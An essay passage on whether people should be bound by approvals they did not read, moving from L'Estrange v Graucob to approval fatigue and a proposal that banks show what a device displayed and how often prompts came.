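The argument for holding people responsible for approvals they didn't read is an old one. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner had signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and an English court held that the terms still bound her. Other people have to be able to rely on a signature, and only the signer can make sure they have read what they sign. If approvers could cancel an approval by saying they hadn't looked, no supplier could safely accept one. Approvers would also have less reason to read, and a dishonest approver could use the same excuse after any payment they regretted.

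The opposing view is that whoever designs the approval prompts also influences how closely people read them. A service that asks for 50 approvals in an afternoon can predict that people will stop reading, and Anthropic's results suggest that they may miss 95% of dangerous requests as a result. If each approval shifts liability to the customer, the service has a reason to ask for more. The customer would bear losses that the service could have prevented more cheaply by combining requests, setting limits or checking the payee.

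How far an approval should bind an account holder depends on how the bank asks for it and how often. If the bank asks them to approve a payment twice a month, shows the payee and amount on a trusted display and makes refusal easy, it is fair to hold them to what they approved. It is much less fair for the fiftieth prompt of the day. A bank that relies on an approval in a dispute should therefore have to produce the signature and also show what the device displayed, how many other requests the account holder received that day and how often they had refused one.
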